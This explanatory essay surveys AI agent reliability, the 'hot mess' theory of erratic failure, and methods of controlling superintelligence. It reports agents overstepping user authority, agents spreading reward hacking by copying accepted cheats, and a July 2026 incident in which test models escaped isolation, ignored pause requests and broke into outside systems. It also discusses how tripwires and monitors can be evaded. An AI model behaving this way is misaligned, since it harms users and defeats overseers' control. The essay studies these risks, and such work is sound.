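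An agent's average failure rate can fall as it works even if the agent doesn't get more careful. Suppose the agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. After five hours, nearly all the surviving attempts are on the tasks with the longer half-life, and the average failure rate has dropped to a quarter of its starting value, although the rate on each task never changed.

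If an agent catches and repairs nine out of ten errors at every stage, ruinous errors become ten times rarer. The constant-rate formula still holds, but every horizon is ten times as long. The formula fails when an agent's ability to repair errors depends on where it is in the task. In a search for a formal proof, for example, the checker rejects every invalid step, so an error wastes time but doesn't ruin the attempt, and success can become more likely the longer the agent works. The risk of failure can also rise as a task goes on. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Bing Chat became stranger and more argumentative in long conversations in 2023, until Microsoft limited their length.

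### What measured horizons show

METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which allow a test at a success level with more data. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Given the 50% figure, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while a falling failure rate with Hamilton's typical k of 0.6 predicts 21 minutes. The measured value is much closer to the prediction from the falling rate.

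However, this may be partly due to how METR calculates its horizons. METR fits a logistic curve to success against how long each task takes humans, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Corrections that large would give GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 89 minutes and an 80% horizon of 50 minutes. A constant rate would then predict an 80% horizon of 29 minutes, which is too low instead of too high. The 80% horizons therefore can't show which model is right.

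Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks hardly got harder for AI as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes. If AI systems had a constant failure rate per minute of human time and a long half-life, they would fail a 30-minute task about 15 times as often as a 2-minute one.

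The growth of time horizons is better established than their exact length. METR put the best horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and found in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long horizons are especially hard to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

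These results come largely from software tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ordinary work inside AI companies may be even harder. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares in-house data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from models' general capability scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam addresses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, even a perfect system would have no 80% horizon. Still, a gap of this size makes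 it unsafe to assume that a model that is dependable on tests will be as dependable in an office.

### Whether models know when they are wrong

A fallible machine is much easier to use if it can flag its doubtful answers. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The chatbot gave no sign that it might be wrong about the policy. The customer bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

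In the Princeton study, newer models estimated their overall success rate better but were not reliably better at recognising individual failures. On GAIA, accepting only the answers in which an agent was most confident would have raised accuracy slightly for most models. On the airline test, this would have worked about as well as choosing answers at random, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, whose confidence was modestly informative. Every agent was severely overconfident on the airline test.

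Suppose an overseer has time to review a fifth of an agent's work, and the agent is wrong 10% of the time. If the agent is always less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, she can catch every error by reviewing the fifth it is least confident in. If its confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, she catches only about a fifth of the errors, even if its average confidence matches its average success rate.

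Confidence scores depend on the agent's answer to a single question after the task. Another test, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know, as a share of the questions they don't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports late-October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

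If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, a guessing rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers and 16 admissions of ignorance. A rate of 4% means one or two wrong answers. The rate has to be read together with accuracy, because a model could lower it by declining questions it would have got right. Even so, such large differences between leading models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them, and that greater capability doesn't remove it.

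### Catching up or separate work

In *New Paper*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reliability will hold back the use of agents unless developers work on it separately. They give three reasons they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. Accuracy might rise so far that the remaining failures no longer matter. And reliability could be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy, since a straight line through their results reaches 100% in three years.

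They don't expect reliability to follow the straight line, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. They think that high-stakes autonomous work needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and that agents based on language models are not on track to reach those rates.

METR's trend is more encouraging, even if each tenfold cut in failures is equally hard. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the failure rate within a task is constant, failures on a task of fixed length become ten times rarer each year. If k is 0.6 instead, a tenfold reduction takes about 20 months. A system that now succeeds on half of 27-hour tasks would reach 99% in about two years and 99.999% in about five with a constant failure rate, or in about three and eight years with k at 0.6. The lag in reliability would then close without special effort, at least on tasks with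 checkable answers.

This calculation extends the trend far beyond the data, and its prediction would be hard to check. To show that a system fails less than once in a thousand tasks, testers need thousands of tasks with almost perfect marking, but nearly half the original airline tasks contained errors. The length of the tasks people give machines also changes. If people assign longer tasks as horizons grow, the share that fails may hardly change, even though the machine has become far more dependable on the tasks it did before.

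Developers have a stronger case for working separately on a model's ability to recognize its mistakes than on reducing their number. Calibration and compliance with rules have improved, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for both, although they can't confirm it. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, hasn't kept pace with accuracy, and the most accurate agent in their study could hardly do it. The low guessing rates of Google's models suggest that developers can improve this ability if they try. Relying on general progress to improve it in a superintelligence would be risky, because people would often be unable to check the system's work and would need it to tell them which answers to doubt.

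## Whether the failures of abler systems are consistent or erratic

The failures of a very able machine might all push in the same direction, or they might have no pattern. The argument that an intelligence explosion would end human control assumes consistent failures, from a machine that steadily pursues a wrong goal. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed the opposite in his "hot mess" theory, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, a single goal explains less of what they do.

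Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the theory on language models. The resulting paper, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### Bias and variance

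Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. Its error has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance (variance ÷ error).

For example, suppose a question has four options and A is right. Each answer is represented by four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. Choosing A gives an error of 0, and any other choice gives 2. A model that chooses A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time has an average error of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Its average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0), so bias² is (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8² = 1.28. The remaining 0.32 is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.32 ÷ 1.6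 = 0.2.

| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 20%, B 80% | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Each option 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row is the most accurate but has the highest error-incoherence. This is possible because the score measures the composition of a model's errors, regardless of how many it makes.

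### What the hot mess study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tasks were science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per task. Their main results use a version of the split based on logarithms, but the version above gave similar trends.

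The clearest result was that errors became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. Long reasoning would still be a warning sign of scattered errors, but it would not cause them.

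The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less erratic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the erratic share of error stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions, but on the hard ones their bias shrank faster than their variance.

The researchers also trained toy networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias again fell much faster than variance. The larger networks were closer to the target on average, but their attempts still scattered around it. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

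The paper also includes Sohl-Dickstein's survey from 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by how well a single goal explained each entity's behaviour. The entities that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent. These results reflect the impressions of only eleven raters.

Raising the reasoning budget, a setting for how much a model thinks about every question, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models notice and correct their mistakes. The effect was much smaller than the difference between long and short attempts at the same question.

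### A second look at the same data

The trend with model size may come from the score itself. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that in the logarithmic version, nearly all of a model's error on a question counts as variance whenever its most common answer is right. They ran invented answers through Hägele's code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A model that goes from usually wrong to usually right will therefore appear more erratic, even if it changes its answer less often.

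Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the study's raw data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model in each of three model families was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures.

The trend with reasoning length is harder to explain this way. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, which should lower the score, but the score rises.

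Scattered answers can also have innocent causes, such as an ambiguous question or a model with no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, asked each one 20 times, and had another model sort the responses into incompatible positions. Responses from OpenAI and Anthropic models fell into an average of only 1.06 positions per question.

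Models that researchers had deliberately trained on a narrow bad habit were much less consistent. One that had learned to write insecure code gave five incompatible answers when asked who it was. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for a machine that consistently pursues a wrong goal, but many of them are closer to erratic. The inconsistency may be a side effect of narrow training, since adding ordinary data restored consistency in two other models.

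### From exam errors to wrong goals

Even a perfect measure of how much a model's exam answers vary might reveal little about its goals, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer about a chemical reaction has a false belief rather than a plan. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM similarly objects that the smallest networks in the toy experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. RobertM also thinks that results from such small models can't be extended to superintelligence.

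RobertM also objects that the erratic share of error can grow while total error shrinks to almost nothing, and that the small consistent part may be the dangerous one. If a machine makes a thousand harmless slips and one well-planned attempt to disable its off switch, 99.9% of its failures are erratic. A machine that hid its aims would also look erratic but friendly during testing, because it would make only unintended mistakes then.

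Two of the researchers replied in the discussion of the post. One conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion because they had studied only whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. The team revised the blog post.

The other researcher defended the main argument. Trends in measured error have often held from toy systems up to the largest models, and this researcher trusts them more than thought experiments about superintelligence. A machine with tiny bias would also be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ from one occasion to the next. A machine that hides its aims would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about something people don't want.

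The last reply is correct by definition, but a test can count only the failures that occur during it. Graham's reanalysis weakens the reply about trends, since the direction of the trend with size depends on the measure.

A commenter gave a better reason to think the study is relevant. A machine that pursues the wrong goal very effectively usually gains nothing by acting at random, so its failures should resemble one another. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence that a machine is not of this kind, though the same commenter called the study's evidence "extremely weak". Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is partly random, as when a poker player varies when to bluff.

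Several critics also argued that AI companies are training machines to complete long projects, which requires consistency. The researchers answered that this training reduces the number of errors but has little effect on what kind remain. Both could be right, because a machine that is steady when it succeeds might still be erratic when it fails.

The theory is no reason to worry less about badly chosen rewards. The tasks in the study had clear right answers, so the training goal and the intended goal were nearly the same. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more able model may no longer err at random or depart from its training goal, and would then pursue the wrong goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more research on reward hacking.

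### What repetition can repair

The simplest remedy for erratic errors is to ask the same question several times and combine the answers. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each science question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

Majority voting has the same limit. Suppose three voters each make an error 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

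3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the group is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three are identical and always make the same errors, the group is still wrong 10% of the time. If half of each voter's errors come from a flaw they all share, the group is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and no number of extra voters can bring this below 5%.

Voting can make a consistent mistake more common. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among three attempts is wrong 65% of the time.

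Many real errors repeat. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems. On a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of one small OpenAI model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Majority voting filtered out the random errors but left failures like these. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow a path in an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, their wrong sequences were identical between 42% and 74% of the time, which would almost never happen by chance.

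*MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing, also concludes that most errors come from consistent false beliefs. A model that got one version of a question wrong was 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get a second version wrong. This is weaker evidence, because a model that guessed at random on hard questions would also tend to fail both versions.

Failures on easy tasks follow a different pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested models on groups of four similar prompts, and failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others. But different models tended to fail on the same prompt within a group. In groups where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of them on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on random prompts. An error that looks random in one model can therefore be one that many models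 make.

Consulting several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), every model predicted that scientific results would arrive later than they did, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. Averaging such forecasts would still give dates that are too late.

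*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. If this continues, a second superintelligence would be a poor check on the first, even if both were honest.

### How agents come to fail together

Agents that start with independent errors can also acquire shared ones from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the test.

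Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If three agents each cheat independently 7% of the time, a majority vote would approve a cheat about 1.4% of the time. At 94%, it would approve one about 99% of the time.

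An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The example may have suggested that cheating was allowed and shown them how to do it, since its code passed when honest code could not.

Vaid planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, no agents cheated.

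The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the detailed results come from a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show that cheating can spread quickly, but they don't show how often it does in ordinary use.

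A group can also fail consistently even when none of its members does anything forbidden. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight programmers running the same model.

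The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, and only about one with Sonnet 4.6. Greater ability did not always widen the gap. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program, tested the whole program less often, and more often ignored or excused the harm when they found it. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

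Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This suggests that a consistent bias towards a bad result can come from how people divide up the work, even when no agent has a wrong goal.

### What each picture implies for control

If a superintelligence failed erratically, engineers could use many of the methods they already use against accidents, such as independent checks, spare systems and limits on how much one action can affect. The machine would also be easier to stop, because it would not resist in an organised way. Averaging repeated attempts can reduce erratic errors, but only while the machine is still choosing an answer. If its first attempt at running a reactor causes a meltdown, further attempts cannot undo the damage. Rare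 erratic failures are also hard to reproduce, which makes them hard to trace and repair.

An erratic machine could still overpower people. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By this rule, a machine with a thousand times a person's ability that applied only 1% of it coherently would be ten times as effective as a perfectly coherent person. A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence.

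If a machine fails consistently, asking it the same question many times and taking the majority answer is useless, but testing may work very well. If a model fails whenever a fraction is 2/7, an engineer can reproduce the failure by trying 2/7, then check whether a repair has worked. Testing would not work on a machine that fails consistently but only when it expects not to be caught, so overseers would have to depend on barriers and formal proofs.

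Overseers who rely on several machines to check each other also have to keep the machines' errors independent. Vaid's results suggest that checkers should not see one another's verdicts before giving their own, and that rejected cheats should be removed from the shared record. But agents work in teams so that they can build on each other's work, and these restrictions make that harder.

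## When unreliability or loss of control would matter

A machine's failures, whether consistent or erratic, do grave harm only if the machine is in a position to cause it. Some writers expect people to keep unreliable machines out of such positions, which would prevent much of the problem.

### Whether people would trust an undependable machine

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they think people can stop those capabilities from turning into power. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether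 a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, largely because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used.

They also expect careless companies to lose out to competitors. Uber and Cruise took more risks with self-driving cars than Waymo did, and both fell behind it. People also won't give a machine major work until they trust it with minor work. If a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would redesign it long before it ran a factory.

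This filter catches only the faults that show up in minor work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her real email after it had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction while compressing the mail into its working memory. It started deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Yue had followed roughly the procedure that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The case also supports the argument in Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that people can oversee agents only if builders design usable ways to do it.

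SmarterArticles also reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding their users' authority in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different, depending on how often agents meet the situations that testers choose. But *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases to base its test scenarios on. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegation, counted 498 cases of agents going beyond their task and 276 of agents taking consequential steps without asking, but only 81 of agents asking for permission they didn't need. People probably complain more about lost files than about needless questions, so the true imbalance may be smaller.

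The stakes in such cases are often modest. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes one where the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. But institutions also use unreliable machines for grave tasks when they don't know that the machines are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a hospital would have restricted the agent's permissions and kept backups, but one of their own examples is of hospitals using a faulty tool. The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave the answer away in testing.

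Competition makes this more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem, and that regulation ended them in industries such as meatpacking and aviation. They concede that regulation has not done so for social media, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. Harm from a superintelligence's economic advice would be similarly hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although competition there could be especially fierce. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

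Adoption could also be faster because copying a machine takes minutes, whereas training another surgeon takes years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people still have to change their habits and workflows, however quickly software becomes available. This is a good argument about existing AI, but it is weaker for a superintelligence, which could do much of the reorganising itself.

A machine can also do harm before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models escaped their isolation in July 2026, during tests of hacking ability run with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that Hugging Face had never chosen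 to give any power. This is a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment.

### Whether an unreliable machine could carry out a long plan

A second reason for optimism is that seizing control would take many steps, and an unreliable machine would get one of them wrong. If a plan has 50 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all 50 succeed at the first attempt is about 0.5%.

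That calculation assumes that a single mistake ends the plan. Suppose instead that the machine can try a failed step again unless somebody notices the failure. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that people notice a failure and stop the machine, the chance of eventually completing a step is

s / (s + d(1 − s))

For 50 steps with s = 0.9, the results are:

| Chance that people notice a failure and stop the machine | Chance that the plan succeeds |
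|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 5% | 76% |
| 0 | 100% |

Unreliability therefore protects people only as far as they notice the failures and act on them. The agents in the July incident interfered with one another's work, ignored requests to pause, and misunderstood how the test was scored. But they could keep trying, and they shared what worked on an improvised message board, so one agent's success helped the rest. In late May a team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access, but the people who led the response to a related incident in early July did not know how significant these signs were. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, 11 days after they regained access to the internet. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, but it did not know who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American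 Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

None of these agents was trying to take control from people, and a plan to do that would probably include physical steps that are harder to repeat and hide. The argument from unreliability is strongest for those steps and weakest for attacks on computer systems, where a failed attempt sets the attacker back little and often goes unnoticed.

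### Many bounded services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs a single superintelligent agent. He expects superhuman ability to come from a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task. A superhuman translator, for example, might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is to turn one text into another. If developers reward both quality and efficiency, training should focus the translator's computation on translating. A translator that finishes its task within a minute has little use for extra resources or for continuing to run afterward. Services that design and test AI systems could still produce better services very quickly, without any machine rewriting itself.

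Drexler also doubts that competition would force people to hand their most important decisions to machines. Traders and armies have reasons to let machines make fast tactical choices. But strategic choices carry higher stakes and depend less on speed, and people can evaluate a machine's advice before acting on it.

However, some customers would want the open-ended agent. An investor might pay a lot for a machine that makes as much money as possible without supervision, and a collection of services that waits for instructions wouldn't do that. Drexler accepts that people will want AI systems that plan and act, and presents the services model partly as a recommendation.

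The July incident also shows that bounded tasks don't guarantee bounded behaviour. Each agent had a separate puzzle to solve by finding a hidden answer in a piece of software. Some agents stopped working on their own puzzles and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Most already had the right answer, but they continued for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring also required proof that they had found it in the intended way. Even a finite task can give a machine reason to continue indefinitely if the machine is never sure that it has finished.

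Drexler's approach suggests rewarding efficiency as a remedy, which would have discouraged the enormous amounts of reasoning that the agents mainly responsible used. Of the puzzles they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had solved. A bounded service therefore also needs a limit on effort and an acceptable way to give up. But a developer who wants a machine to solve unsolved problems will be reluctant to let it give up early.

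### What safety costs in helpfulness

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes four ways to limit what a machine can do. Each makes the machine less helpful, though some reduce its helpfulness much less than others.

Confinement cuts the machine off from the world, for example by keeping it on an isolated computer and letting it communicate only through a text screen. The theorem about containment doesn't rule this out, since a barrier can work without predicting what the machine will do. But useful work requires openings in the barrier. OpenAI had given its isolated models access to an internal service so that they could install software, and the models used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Removing the service would have closed that route, but it would also have prevented the models from doing tasks that needed the software.

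Incentive methods make it in the machine's interest to cooperate. Bostrom suggests, for example, giving the machine the goal of earning reward tokens that only its makers can issue. They would issue tokens for good work and withhold them for bad behaviour. But people can reward only the quality they recognise, so the machine would have no reason to improve its work beyond what its judges could recognise. It would also have a reason to seize the tokens if it ever became strong enough.

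Stunting limits the machine's computing power or the information it receives. This weakens the abilities that people build a superintelligence for. It is also hard to know how much information to withhold, since a capable machine may infer a great deal from a little data. Restrictions on particular abilities can also hinder legitimate users. Fortune (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to use a commercial AI model to defend itself in July, the model's safety limits on hacking obstructed the work, and the company switched to an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of this problem a year earlier, arguing that such limits hinder defenders while determined attackers use other tools.

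A tripwire shuts a machine down when it shows signs of dangerous behaviour. Bostrom imagines a decoy network socket that appears to lead to the internet but triggers a shutdown. A tripwire causes little disruption until it gives a false alarm. Suppose a machine takes a million actions a day, one of them is dangerous, and the tripwire catches 99% of dangerous actions but also stops 0.1% of harmless ones. The tripwire will stop the machine about 1,000 times a day, and at most one of those stops will be justified. The operators will be tempted to make the tripwire less sensitive or to restart the machine without looking closely. If they adjust the machine until the alarms stop, the machine may only have learned to avoid the tripwire.

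Taken to the extreme, these methods produce a machine with no inputs, outputs or tasks, which would be about as safe as a machine can be, but useless. How much usefulness a restriction removes depends on the machine's job. Blocking email would not make a machine translator less useful, but it would make a machine that manages a company's correspondence almost useless. Training a machine to have no preference about when it shuts down also reduces its usefulness more in some jobs than in others.

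### Machines that only answer questions

This trade-off is smaller for an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions, because it doesn't need to act on the world and so loses less of its usefulness when confined. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recommended in 2019 that if superintelligence were only a decade away, developers should build an oracle without internet access instead of a general-purpose agent.

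Even a narrow channel can be useful. If a machine may answer only yes or no, 20 answers are enough to pick out one compound from a million candidates, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Chemists could then test that compound. But the machine could not explain its choice, and a reactor design would take billions of such answers. A narrow channel works best for problems whose answers are short and easy to check.

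When a machine's answer is long and hard to check, the machine acts through the people who follow it. This would happen, for example, if a government carried out a thousand-page plan it didn't understand.

The machine might also manipulate its readers. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if a client adopts it. An honest description persuades the client half the time, and a misleading one 90% of the time. If developers score the machine by actual results, the honest description scores 5 on average and the misleading one scores 9. Drexler proposes scoring advice by how well it would work if the client followed it. Both descriptions then score 10, so the machine gains nothing by misleading the client. This is an improvement, but it relies on good predictions of results, and Drexler concedes that competition may still favour machines whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

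Oracles are also easy to turn into agents. A user can ask what command to run next, run it, report the result and ask again, and a short program can do this without the user. Developers have already built such programs around language models, because customers wanted the work done for them. An oracle nearly avoids the trade-off between safety and convenience when people can check its work, but otherwise it stays safe only while its owners do without the convenience of an agent.

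### Whether control is the right aim

A well-aligned machine might need little control, but people could not be sure they had one. Suppose control would reduce a machine's benefits by a tenth, and an uncontrolled, misaligned machine would do harm a hundred times as large as the full benefits. If control would prevent that harm, it is worthwhile unless the chance of misalignment is below one in a thousand. As evidence of alignment accumulates, people could reasonably relax control, preferably in ways they can reverse.

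A more serious objection is that obedient machines would also obey bad people. A tyrant needs soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but perfectly obedient machines would not refuse. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mentions that a group might use AI to seize power over everyone else. Bales also observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. Restrictions meant to contain a superintelligence could make this danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power, which they consider a more pressing risk than an uncontrollable machine.

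A machine could accept correction without obeying every order. For example, it could refuse to help with a coup and still let people switch it off. But whoever has the right to retrain it could remove the refusal, so it matters who holds that right. Requiring several independent people to approve such changes would help, but it would also slow corrections in an emergency.

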